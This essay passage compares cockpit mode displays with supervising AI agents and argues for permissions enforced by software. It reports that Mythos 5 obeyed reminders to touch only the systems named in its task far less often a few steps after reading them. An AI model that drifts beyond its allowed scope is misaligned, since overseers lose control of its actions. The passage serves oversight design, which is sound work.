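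Training people on every mode does not work for the model, but it may work for the software around it. That software has modes in the old sense, such as whether an agent has permission to send email, waits for approval, or can reach the internet. There are few of them, a user can learn what each allows, and a display can report them from the actual settings. In the security exercises, an indicator driven by the network connection itself would have contradicted what everyone had told the model.

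A dialled altitude stays set until somebody changes it, but a language-model agent may become less likely to follow an instruction as it keeps working. When Anthropic's investigators reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. So even if an agent has acknowledged a limit, its supervisor can't assume that it will still follow that limit an hour later. A permission that the software enforces is more like a dialled altitude.

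The user of an agent usually has more time to ask questions than a pilot does. A pilot on final approach can't pause the airliner to ask why it is slowing down, but a user can halt an agent, read the record and restart it from an earlier step. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, so an answer is often still useful after the agent has acted. Users need to know which actions are irreversible so that they can ask about them before the agent acts.
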